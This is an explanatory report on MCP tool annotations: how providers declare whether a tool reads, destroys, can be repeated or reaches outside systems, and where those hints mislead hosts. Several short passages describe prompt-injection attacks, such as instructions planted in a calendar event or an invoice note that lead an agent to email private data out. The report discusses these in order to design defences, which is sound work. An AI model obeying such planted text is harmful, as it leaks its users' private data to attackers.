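# How tool providers declare the side effects, reversibility and repeatability of the tools AI agents use

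## What a tool call can leave behind

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools to act on the world. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the agent. For example, it might look up an order, delete a file, charge a card or send a message. People other than the agent's developer publish many of these tools. The model mostly relies on a tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs, and often cannot tell from these whether a call only reads, whether anyone can undo the result, or whether it is safe to repeat the call. Publishers can state these properties alongside the tool and build their services so that the statements are true.

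### Who stands behind a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its latest revision dates from 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. MCP divides the work between a host and a server. The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and, according to MCP's published architecture, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. The server is a program that offers tools and carries out calls, either on the user's machine or on the internet.

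In a typical call, the host fetches the list of tools from the server and gives it to the model. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments. The host may ask the user for permission before it forwards the call to the server. The server translates the call into a form the system behind it understands, often a request to a company's web API, the interface other programs use to access the company's service. That system makes the change and sends an answer back along the same path, where it can get lost at any stage.

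The tool provider is whoever publishes the tool's definition, and the service owner is whoever runs the system whose state the call changes. They are sometimes the same party. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code connects to a server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service whose owner also documents the server. The editor then connects to a server for local files. The protocol's project publishes that server, but the files it changes belong to the user.

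The person who writes a tool's description may also have no connection to the company that runs the underlying service. For example, a volunteer might read the public API documentation for a company's invoicing service and publish an MCP server that wraps it. The volunteer may not know how long the company keeps deleted invoices or what it does with a request that arrives twice. The company knows, but it did not write the description and may never have read it. It can also change its service without telling the volunteer.

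Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, trace much of the trouble with agents' actions to the interface between an agent and tools that someone else built. A team that builds both the agent and its tools can record each tool's properties. Otherwise, the agent and its developers have only the information the interface provides. The interface also hides the steps behind a call. For example, booking a flight looks like one action to the agent, but the airline has to carry out a series of further operations, any of which can stall.

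### Side effects, undoing and repeating

A side effect is any change that a call makes outside the caller. It is reversible if someone can later restore the earlier state in full. Reversibility can expire, as with a hotel booking that the guest can cancel free of charge until the evening before. When full restoration is impossible, a compensating action may still help by offsetting the earlier action without erasing it. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money, but the bank statement shows two entries and the shop may be left paying a fee.

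Compensation also can't always undo what others did in response to the original call. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's cases, an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal succeeds, but whatever the supplier did in the meantime still stands, and the agent can't undo it with any further call.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it with the same input has no further effect. It is reversible if its effect can be undone, and an operation can have either property without the other. Deleting a record is idempotent because a second call finds nothing to delete, though it may return an error message where the first returned a confirmation. Getting the record back depends on the service having kept a copy. Adding 1 to a counter is reversible by subtracting 1, but it is not idempotent, because an accidental repeat leaves the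 count wrong.

"Destructive" and "irreversible" mean different things. Sending an email destroys nothing and only adds a message, but the sender cannot take it back once the recipient has read it, and repeating the call sends a second copy. Changing a customer's address to a given value overwrites data, but it is idempotent, and it is reversible if someone noted the old address.

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can describe all of this. They add another property, commutativity. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference to the result. Additions to a counter commute, since two agents can add to it in any order and reach the same total, but a deletion and an edit of the same record do not. Commutativity is a property of pairs of operations, and it often depends on circumstances. For example, two withdrawals from an account commute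 as long as the balance covers both. A provider therefore cannot declare commutativity with a label on one tool.

### A payment that times out

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a €50 subscription. The task takes two calls, one to charge the card and one to open the subscription. The agent makes the first call, but the host times out after thirty seconds without a response. The payment may have failed, it may have succeeded but the response was lost, or it may still be in progress.

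This problem is not unique to AI. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the same problem for any program that asks a web service to create something and gets no reply in time. The program faces an unknown outcome, meaning that it cannot reliably tell whether its request took effect, and it does not know whether it can safely ask again.

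To continue the task, the agent can repeat the payment, assume it succeeded, or issue a refund and start over.

| What really happened | Agent repeats the payment | Agent assumes success | Agent issues a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment failed | One charge, as intended | A subscription nobody has paid for | A refund with no charge behind it |
| The payment succeeded | Two charges | Correct | Money back, ready for a fresh start |
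| The payment is still under way | Possibly two charges | Correct only if the payment then goes through | The refund may fail and the charge arrive afterwards |

Every column contains at least one bad result, and the agent cannot tell which row it is in. Repeating the call is even riskier if the tool uses a language model, because the second attempt may have a different effect rather than duplicate the first. The refund can also be hard to issue, because it often requires the payment's reference number, which the missing answer would have contained.

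Trofimov and Novikov count the blind refund as an error as soon as the agent issues it, even if the accounts later balance, because the agent assumed a fact it did not know. They exempt a refund tool that looks up the original payment and pays back only what it finds, because the check then happens where the payment is recorded. Waiting is not an error either, but it leaves the user without a subscription.

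In a classical database system this doubt is temporary, because the participants run a recovery procedure that settles what happened. A third-party tool runs no such procedure with its callers, so the doubt lasts until the service provides a way to resolve it. This could be an address where the agent can check the payment's status, or an idempotency key, a unique value sent with the request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov argue that without such a mechanism, the agent cannot both finish the task and rule out all of the errors, whatever it does. They derive this from their definitions and leave the formal proof to later work, but it follows a long-known limit on what two parties can establish over an unreliable channel.

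### A run that stops halfway

A run can also end after the charge succeeds and the agent receives the response, because the host crashes, the user shuts the laptop, or the agent reaches its step limit. The customer has then paid €50 but has no subscription. This is a partial state, which is what remains when a task of several steps stops before its end. No call failed, and every outcome is known. An accurate description of the charging tool would not have prevented this, because the problem arose between two calls.

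If the agent reverses the order of the calls and stops after opening the subscription, the customer has a service without having paid for it. A company that suspends unpaid accounts after a week might well prefer that outcome, while one that ships goods on the first day would not. The agent is unlikely to know such rules, which is one reason to ask whether the service owner should define where it is safe to stop.

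Trofimov and Novikov open with an example of a trip that goes wrong even though every tool call succeeds. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If it had checked both prices before booking anything, it would have seen that the trip was over budget and could have abandoned it at no cost.

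Asking first is not always enough. When a task needs several irreversible changes at different services, the agent has to make them one after another, and a crash partway through can leave only some of them made. Preventing this requires the services to cooperate, for instance by letting the agent prepare a change and confirm it later. Other actions can also rely on a partial state while it lasts. In another case, one branch of an agent's work reserves a meeting room and a second branch sends out invitations that name the room. The agent then cancels the first branch, so the invitations name a room that is no longer booked.

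### An early declaration: HTTP's safe and idempotent methods

Providers of web services have been declaring some of these properties for three decades. Every request in HTTP, the protocol of the web, specifies a method. GET retrieves a page or other data, POST submits something for processing, PUT stores a given version of something at an address, and DELETE removes what is stored there. Browsers send a GET when a user follows an ordinary link, so developers who use a link to trigger an action are declaring, even if unintentionally, that following it only retrieves something.

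*HTTP/1.0* (Berners-Lee and colleagues, 1996) recorded the convention that GET and its variant HEAD should only retrieve information, and called such methods "safe". Browsers could then treat POST differently to make users aware of a possibly unsafe action. The next version, *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding and colleagues, 1997), had a section on both safe and idempotent methods.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the current standard, defines all safe methods as idempotent, along with PUT and DELETE. POST is neither safe nor idempotent. Both properties concern only what the client asked for, so a server may still log every request. Because PUT is idempotent, a client can resend a PUT request if the connection drops. It should not automatically repeat a POST unless it can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. A proxy, which relays requests for others, must never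 automatically repeat a POST.

HTTP methods do not show whether an action can be reversed. After a successful DELETE, the server may have destroyed the data or only removed the link between the data and its address; the standard allows either. The methods also do not always distinguish searches from changes. Developers have long sent complex searches by POST, which is also used to change data, because the search terms did not fit easily into an address. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has addressed this with QUERY, a safe and idempotent method that can carry such a search in the body of the request.

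### The Web Accelerator, May 2005

For years, sites could break the convention without noticeable consequences because people did the clicking. On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching pages before the user asked for them. That same week, the Chicago software company 37signals had launched Backpack, a web-based personal organiser whose delete functions were ordinary links.

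Within a day, users reported that their Backpack pages had disappeared. Jason Fried, the company's president, explained in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". The confirmation pop-up gave no protection, because it ran in the browser and the accelerator requested the link's address directly. Willison noted the same day, in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005), that a password did not help either. The accelerator worked inside the user's own session, which search engines' crawlers had never reached.

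*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported deleted accounts, while Fried had described deleted pages, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. The cause was also briefly in dispute. Some developers who commented on Fried's post could not get the accelerator to follow their own delete links. One suspected a separate fault that sent people pages meant for other users, which Google had confirmed at up to five sites. But 37signals had traced its deletions to prefetching, and a programmer told Hicks that the accelerator kept logging him out of his email, apparently by following the sign-out link.

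Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because Google assumed that links which performed actions would contain one. Fried conceded that deletion belonged behind a button, but said that Google had to deal with sites as they were actually built. In the comments on Fried's post, David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals, pointed out that under the standard at the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" take such actions, which is weaker than a prohibition, and that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception. Others replied that a site which deletes on GET is broken. One commenter noted that Blogger, Google's own blogging service, also used a plain link to delete comments.

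The current standard supports the critics. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, Fielding and colleagues require the resource owner to disable that action for requests that use a safe method. The rule is workable because, on the web, whoever chooses the method usually also runs the system behind it. 37signals controlled both and had a block in place within half an hour of finding the cause. The volunteer with the invoicing server could correct a mistaken hint in the MCP tool definition just as quickly, but could not make the company's service match the original hint.

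## The four behaviour hints in the Model Context Protocol

A provider can describe how a tool behaves in optional fields of the tool's definition, which MCP calls annotations. They are MCP's counterpart to HTTP's safe and idempotent methods. Four of them are yes-or-no hints: `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint`. A fifth, `title`, holds a display name. The server sends the annotations with the tool's name, description and inputs when the host requests the list of tools, so the host has them before the first call.

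The volunteer from the earlier example, who wraps a company's invoicing service, might publish this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_invoice",
  "description": "Delete an invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "invoice_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["invoice_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
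    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

### What each hint means

The protocol's schema, which formally describes its messages, defines each hint in a short comment. The protocol's Python software development kit reproduces these comments. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, pairs each hint with a decision that a host could base on it.

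| Hint | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | true | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating a call may have a further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
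| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool works within a closed domain | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

`readOnlyHint` resembles HTTP's "safe" property. The HTTP standard makes an exception for logging, but the schema does not, nor does it define "environment". A provider whose search tool writes to an audit log must therefore decide for itself whether the tool is read-only. Following HTTP and calling it read-only seems sensible, because few tools on a well-run service would otherwise qualify.

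`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is `false`. `destructiveHint` is `true` if a tool may destroy something and `false` if it only adds, so a tool that usually adds but sometimes overwrites should be marked `true`.

If `idempotentHint` is true and accurate, the host can repeat the timed-out payment call without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. A false value doesn't help the host deal with the unknown outcome.

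`openWorldHint` also matters after a call, because text a tool brings back from outside may contain instructions someone planted for the model. The schema's example of an open world is web search, and its example of a closed one is a memory tool, which stores an agent's own notes. Providers have a lot of freedom in classifying tools between these two. Hungerford and colleagues note that "external" could mean beyond the local machine or beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation of a sales software company, sets the hint to true for every Outreach tool because each one reaches Outreach's own backend. On that reading, nearly every tool on the internet is open-world, and the hint no longer distinguishes a web search from a customer database lookup.

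### Why an unannotated tool counts as the worst case

All four hints are optional so that developers can publish a server without first learning about annotations. Under the schema's defaults, a tool without annotations counts as one that may change things, destroy data, do further harm when repeated and reach the outside world. A deletion tool therefore doesn't look harmless if its provider forgets to annotate it. However, a host that follows the defaults will also ask the user to confirm a harmless action, such as a weather lookup, if the tool has no annotations.

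Each hint defaults to the riskier value, so a provider can change a tool's presumed behaviour only by declaring it safer. Writing `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that modifies data means the same as omitting the field. The declarations that add information are that a tool only reads data, only adds data, is safe to repeat, or stays within a closed domain. A malicious provider would want a host to accept these same claims.

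The defaults have an effect only if the host applies them. The Python kit stores an omitted hint as the empty value `None` instead of filling in the default, and Python treats `None` as false in a simple yes-or-no test. A developer who tests `destructive_hint` that way will therefore classify an unannotated tool as non-destructive, the opposite of the schema's default. The same test gives the right answer for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, whose defaults are false, so a developer could easily miss the error.

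### Sixteen combinations, ten meanings

Four yes-or-no hints allow 16 combinations, but under the schema's comments these have only ten distinct meanings. When `readOnlyHint` is true, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have no meaning, so the eight combinations differ only in `openWorldHint` and describe two kinds of tool, one that reads from a closed domain and one that reads from an open world. When `readOnlyHint` is false, the other three hints all count, and each of the eight combinations has its own meaning.

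A provider can also omit any hint, so there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to fill in the four fields. An omitted hint takes its default, so the 81 ways express only ten meanings. Sixteen of the 81 express the worst case, from a definition with no hints to one with all four set to their worst-case values.

The order in which a host checks the hints also matters, because a tool that declares only `readOnlyHint: true` still has the default `destructiveHint: true`. A host that checks `destructiveHint` first will warn the user about a tool that cannot change anything.

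None of the ten meanings covers reversibility. A provider can declare that a tool makes additive or destructive changes and that repeating a call is harmless, but not that someone can restore the earlier state or how long they have to do so.

### An invoicing service, line by line

Suppose the volunteer's server offers five tools. A careful reading of the schema gives these annotations, with a dash where a hint has no meaning:

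| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | true | – | – | false |
| `create_invoice` | false | false | false | false |
| `set_invoice_status` | false | true | true | false |
| `delete_invoice` | false | true | true | false |
| `email_invoice` | false | false | false | true |

`list_invoices` retrieves records and changes nothing. Its domain is closed in the sense that it covers one company's invoices, although it would be open-world under Outreach's reading.

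`create_invoice` adds a record and overwrites nothing, so it is not destructive. A second call with the same arguments normally creates a second invoice with its own number. The company's service might recognise the duplicate and ignore it, but the volunteer does not know whether it does, and should leave `idempotentHint` at false.

`set_invoice_status` changes an invoice's status, for example from "open" to "paid". The new value replaces the old one, so the update is not purely additive, even though the user can set the status back. The tool is idempotent as long as the status is only a label, because marking an invoice as paid twice leaves it paid. If the company's service emails the customer every time someone sets the status to "sent", the tool reaches the outside world and a repeat call sends a second email. The company could add such a feature at any time, which would make the volunteer's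 existing annotations wrong.

`delete_invoice` is both destructive and idempotent. In the documentation of the MCP toolkit for Nuxt, a web framework, a tool that deletes a user account has the same four hint values.

`set_invoice_status` and `delete_invoice` get the same annotations. A host that relies on the hints alone has to treat a status change, which the user can quickly undo, the same way as a deletion that may be permanent.

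### Cases that the hints describe badly

`email_invoice` is irreversible but, by the schema's wording, non-destructive, and Hungerford and colleagues likewise advise providers to set `destructiveHint: false` on additive operations. A host that warns only about destructive tools will therefore send the email without a warning. Because no hint covers irreversibility, a provider that wants a warning has to set `destructiveHint` to true, even though the tool does not fit the definition. The host will then probably ask first. Mislabelling the tool this way seems better than going without the warning, because the user can dismiss an unnecessary dialog with a click, while an invoice sent to the wrong customer reveals someone else's business dealings.

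Deletion into a recycle bin causes the reverse problem. Suppose the company keeps deleted invoices for 30 days. `delete_invoice` still removes something from the list of invoices, so it does not make "only additive updates", and `destructiveHint` stays true. The provider has no field for the 30-day period and can only mention it in the description, where it may reach the model but not a host's approval rules. If deleting an item already in the bin erases it permanently, a retry makes the deletion irreversible, so `idempotentHint` must be false.

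The effect of some tools depends on their arguments. A `run_query` tool, for example, executes whatever command the model writes in SQL, the standard language for databases, and that command could list overdue invoices or delete the entire table. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, uses a similar tool, `execute_sql`, to illustrate another feature and gives it no annotations. The provider attaches the hints to the tool before anyone knows the arguments, so accurate hints have to cover the worst command the tool would accept. The provider therefore has to leave the defaults in place, which gives the host grounds to interrupt the user for every harmless search.

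A provider can avoid this by offering one tool for changes and another, `read_query`, that connects to the database through an account without write permission. With the restricted account, `readOnlyHint: true` is accurate for the database whatever command the model sends. Checking that a command begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading, is not enough, because in many databases a SELECT can call a stored function that writes.

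### How the hints came about

In February 2025, before the hints existed, bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, suggested a simpler signal, a single flag for operations that need the user's explicit confirmation. The developer's company, Crunchloop, built MCP servers for its customers' internal platforms and had been relying on written instructions telling the model to ask first, which it sometimes failed to do. With a flag in the protocol, the host's code could require confirmation. Tools without the flag would be treated as non-sensitive.

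Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed the hints, which were added to the protocol in its revision of 26 March 2025. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but asked what a host should do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

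As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires hosts to distrust hints by default, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. Under the rule on the tools page, clients (the host's side of the protocol) "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The wording is the same in the March 2025 revision, the November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the current one. The comment in the schema more bluntly tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

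Under this rule and the defaults, Spahr-Summers's question has a fairly definite answer. A host that discards an untrusted server's hints falls back on the defaults, which are the worst case. It could safely believe a hint that a tool is risky, but this would change nothing because the host already assumes the worst. For decisions about approval and retries, hints are therefore useful only when the host has some other reason to trust the server.

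The tools page does not define what makes a server trusted. Even an honest developer can provide a wrong hint through ignorance. The volunteer with the invoicing server may not know that the company emails customers when an invoice's status changes. A host that trusts the volunteer's good faith would then retry a call that it should not repeat. A server can also change its annotations after the user has approved it. MCPProxy is a program that sits between a host and its servers, and its *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a plan to record each tool's annotations over time and flag a sudden change as suspicious.

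The set of hints has not grown since. Someone proposed a `taskHint` for long-running calls, but the maintainers put that information in a separate field, reasoning that how a server executes a call does not describe the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the changelog for the July 2026 revision, lists no change to the hints, and the Python kit's schema for that revision has the same four with the same defaults. The protocol's list of changes since July, as of late November 2026, also includes no change to them.

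However, the July revision made `idempotentHint` more important. Earlier versions let a host reconnect to an interrupted stream of responses and collect what it had missed, but the maintainers removed this feature. If the stream breaks now, the response is lost, and the maintainers tell clients in the changelog to send the request again with a new identifier. If a host does this automatically with a tool that charges a card, it risks charging the card twice, and the new identifier does not help the server to recognise the repeat.

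### A hint and a contract

Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. A provider that marks `list_invoices` as read-only is giving a hint, and the server could still delete invoices when the host calls the tool. To get a guarantee, the user can give the server an access key that permits only reading, so that the invoicing company's system refuses any deletion regardless of the annotation. A server can also list only the tools that a request's permissions allow, so that a user with read-only access never sees `delete_invoice`. To guard against data leaks, Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

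Hints also don't make a model more resistant to planted instructions. A host can use them to tighten its approval rules after a risky tool has run, but the model is just as likely to follow instructions in a malicious calendar entry whether or not the tool that fetched it has hints.

Since proposals for new annotations were piling up, the three authors offered five provisional questions for judging them in March 2026:

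1. **What would a host do differently?** Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had objected to an early draft of one proposal that he could not see how a host would act on the new fields. If no action changes, the annotation probably does not belong in the protocol.
2. **Does it need trust to be useful?** A false `title` leads to a bad display name at worst. A false `readOnlyHint` can lead a host to skip a confirmation that the user needed.
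3. **Could `_meta` hold it instead?** Tools already have a field for custom metadata. An organisation that runs both host and server can put its own labels there and test them in practice first, although other hosts will not understand them.
4. **Does it help with combinations of tools?** The authors value an annotation more if a host can use it to see what several tools can do together.
5. **Is it a hint or a contract?** If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its purpose calls for enforcement elsewhere, for instance in the system that grants permissions.

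Not all of the existing hints do well on this test. A host that skips confirmation for a "read-only" tool or retries an "idempotent" payment depends on the label being true for that call. The authors answer that a good hint stays useful even if some servers get it wrong. That is reasonable for confirmation dialogs, where trusting a mostly accurate provider spares the user many pointless questions and only occasionally skips a necessary one. It is less convincing for payments, where a single wrong label can lead to a customer being charged twice.

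A reversibility hint would easily do well on the first question, because a host could let a reversible action go ahead and offer an undo button instead of a warning. It would do worse on the second and fifth, because the undo button is useless if the provider was wrong about the recycle bin, and only the service owner can ensure the bin exists.

### Why combinations of tools matter

Each of the four hints describes a single tool, but some dangers arise only when an agent has several. Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a text they are reading. An attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads can therefore get an agent with all three capabilities to collect private data and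 send it out.

Hungerford and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had an MCP server for the calendar and a tool for running code on the user's machine, which together were enough for an attack. Users often combine servers from several providers in one session, so a provider can't know which other tools will be present.

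The invoicing server has all three capabilities by itself. `list_invoices` returns private data, and if customers can add notes to their invoices, it also returns text from outsiders. If `email_invoice` accepts any address, it can send information to anyone. A customer could write a note asking the assistant to email every open invoice to a certain address. The annotations in the table above give little warning of this. They mark `list_invoices` as read-only with a closed domain, so the host might approve it automatically, and they mark `email_invoice` as non-destructive. Only `openWorldHint` on `email_invoice` points to a risk, and the provider could also set that hint to true for `list_invoices` because of the notes.

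Combining tools also affects reversibility. The user can withdraw a new invoice by deleting it, as long as nobody has seen it. Once the agent has called `email_invoice`, deleting the record no longer withdraws the demand for payment. Whether `create_invoice` is reversible depends on a later call to a different tool, and no fixed label on either tool can express that dependence.

### The proposals for more

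A change to the protocol's features normally starts with a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that the maintainers review. In March 2026 Hungerford and colleagues counted five open SEPs for new annotations or closely related features. Three would each add a single label (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`), and the other two are broader.

SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI who found gaps while running MCP in production. It would label the data in requests and responses as well as the tools, so that hosts and servers could track sensitive or untrusted material through a session. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft submitted a draft software kit for it. In the accompanying note, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Sharma (kapil8811) writes that providers could declare whether a tool handles health,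 financial or personal data or login credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its outcome is. With these labels, a host could detect when a session was about to combine the three capabilities of the trifecta, and ask the user or block the call.

SEP-1984 proposes a comprehensive set of annotations for user interfaces and for governance, meaning an organisation's rules on which tools its staff and agents may use. Hefner's objection was to an early draft of it. The proposal is aimed at companies that want a much richer vocabulary, whereas many developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox.

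Discussion #2382 in the specification's repository comes closest to filling the gap that the invoicing example exposed. According to MCPProxy's developers, it suggests a `sensitiveHint` for tools that access private data, an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, and a `reversibleHint` for tools whose effects someone can undo. Only the first two match the trifecta, although the developers describe all three as a direct match. `reversibleHint` addresses damage that an agent can do without any attacker. As a yes-or-no value, it would distinguish the recycle bin from permanent deletion but leave out the 30-day limit.

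WebMCP, a related interface that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, already has a label for untrusted output. The *WebMCPAnnotation interface* page in the documentation for Puppeteer, a browser automation library, lists one hint that a tool changes nothing and another that its output may contain untrusted content, such as text written by users. It lists no hints for destructive or idempotent tools.

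### Open questions and current status

Contributors formed a Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, to consider the MCP proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, puts four draft SEPs on the group's agenda: SEP-1913, SEP-1984, SEP-2417 on model preferences for tools, and SEP-1862, which would let a host check a particular call before making it. The charter also raises the questions of whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer, extensible vocabulary, and how annotations should relate to security and human approval.

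Two of the charter's other questions are whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether a tool's responses should carry them. Annotations that change at runtime could let a server describe a single `run_query` command as read-only, which a fixed label cannot do. If responses carried annotations, `list_invoices` could mark a result that contains customers' notes as untrusted and leave other results unmarked.

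The group can only make recommendations. As of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of the four SEPs as accepted or final. The protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working group to sponsor a proposal before formal review, except in rare cases where the core maintainers sponsor it themselves. An interest group cannot sponsor a proposal, so it would first have to start a working group. The maintainers close a proposal that has had no sponsor for 180 days, but its author can revive it later.

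The maintainers also have other priorities. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 22 August 2026, which covers the following six to twelve months, does not mention the behaviour hints. Its item on "primitive annotations" concerns different labels, which state the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. Proposals outside the roadmap's priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The maintainers may change their plans, but a provider who publishes a tool in the near future will probably have to describe it with the same four hints.

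## How often providers declare these properties, and how accurately

MCP's schema defines the four hints but not how providers should determine their values. Developers make different kinds of mistakes depending on whether they set the values by hand for each tool, copy them from an example, or use a program to derive them from the service's existing interface.

### Where the values come from

A developer who sets the hints by hand needs to know what the service does with each call, and the volunteer with the invoicing server often doesn't. It is easier to copy examples from a framework, such as the patterns for typical tools in Nuxt's documentation, but developers then copy any mistakes too. Quarkiverse's *MCP Annotations*, a guide for Java developers, shows a tool that updates a user's preferences and marks it non-destructive, with the comment "Additive updates only". But a new preference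 replaces the old one, so the tool is destructive under the schema. The guide also marks a weather lookup as idempotent because the same query returns the same result, although idempotence depends on the effects of repeating a call rather than on what it returns.

Some providers don't choose hints for each tool individually. Materialize, a database company, defines one set of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent) as a constant and uses it for all of its server's tools. The hints stay accurate unless someone adds a tool that writes data and forgets to give it different ones. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, infers hints from tool names and treats words such as "set" and "update" as signs of idempotence. It would probably label a tool named `set_invoice_status` idempotent even if every call also emails the customer.

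Many MCP servers wrap a web API whose documentation gives an HTTP method for each operation. A program can translate the methods into hints, but each translation has exceptions:

| HTTP method | Derived hints | A case where they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Read-only | A link that deletes a page, as in Backpack |
| PUT | Destructive, idempotent | A status change that sends an email every time |
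| DELETE | Destructive, idempotent | A second deletion that removes an item from the recycle bin for good |
| POST | Not read-only, not idempotent | A search |

If the invoicing company accepts searches at `POST /invoices/search`, the program sets `readOnlyHint` to false because the method is POST, and leaves the other hints at their defaults. The resulting `search_invoices` tool looks as dangerous as an unannotated one, so a cautious host will ask the user before every search. This mistake only wastes time, whereas the mistake with GET is worse because a host may run a harmful call without asking.

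StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, says in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) that the HTTP method is a poor guide to idempotence once an action involves several steps. Its developers instead label each action with effects such as "read", "search", "write" or "delete", and a program computes three of the hints from those labels. A search sent by POST therefore gets the right hints. However, the program marks every "write" as non-destructive, which understates the effect of an action that overwrites a record unless someone corrects the hint by hand.

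The service owner may already have recorded some of these properties in an interface language, which is used to describe a service formally so that programs can generate code from the description. Amazon Web Services' Smithy lets the owner mark an operation as `readonly` or `idempotent`, and a generator can copy these traits into the corresponding hints. According to Smithy's *Behavior traits*, an operation with a field for an idempotency token also counts as idempotent, provided the caller supplies a token. A harness that fills in a new token at every attempt would lose this protection against repeated effects. Callers should treat operations that are neither read-only nor idempotent as unsafe to retry unless the service's response indicates otherwise.

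Protocol Buffers, Google's interface language, has an option called `idempotency_level`, which a method's owner can use to declare that the method has no side effects or is idempotent. The default is "unknown", which a comment in a library in Apache's code repository describes as suitable for any procedure. Google Cloud's documentation says that programs carrying these calls over HTTP may use GET instead of the default, POST, for side-effect-free methods. Because GET is optional, a search declared free of side effects may still travel by POST. In that case, a generator must read the option rather than the HTTP method to label the search correctly.

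EnterpriseDB's *Building MCP Servers from Protobuf (Part2)* describes how the company generates MCP servers from Protobuf files, and suggests using the HTTP details in those files to structure the tools. Where the owner has filled in `idempotency_level`, it would be a better source for the hints than the HTTP details. None of these markers in either language covers destruction or reversibility, so someone still has to set `destructiveHint` or accept the default.

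### Two counts of annotations

In March 2026 Hungerford and colleagues called the coverage of annotations uneven but gave no figure. Trofimov and Novikov then counted the annotations, using a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, taken on 27 July 2026. Of its 18,688 distinct servers, they left out 9,454 that had no internet address to query, because they would have had to run the software themselves. They requested lists of tools from the other 9,234 without logging in, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Most of the servers that did not answer failed to connect.

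A single publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 1,274 of these servers and 45.0% of the tools, and sets all four hints on every tool. The totals look quite different without it:

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

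Pipeworx's template marks tools as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This combination covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other providers, so the high overall figure reflects one company's template more than separate decisions about each tool. Other providers distinguish between tools, but only coarsely. Among servers that send any hints, the median server uses its most common combination for 79.4% of its tools.

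Although 65.8% of tools have a `destructiveHint`, the hint applies to only 12.9% of all tools because providers marked the others that have it as read-only. Providers declared 3.1% of all tools destructive and 9.8% purely additive, so they chose the milder value about three times out of four where the hint applies. This doesn't show that they mislabelled any tools, since many tools do only add records, and providers can also indicate that a tool is destructive by omitting the field.

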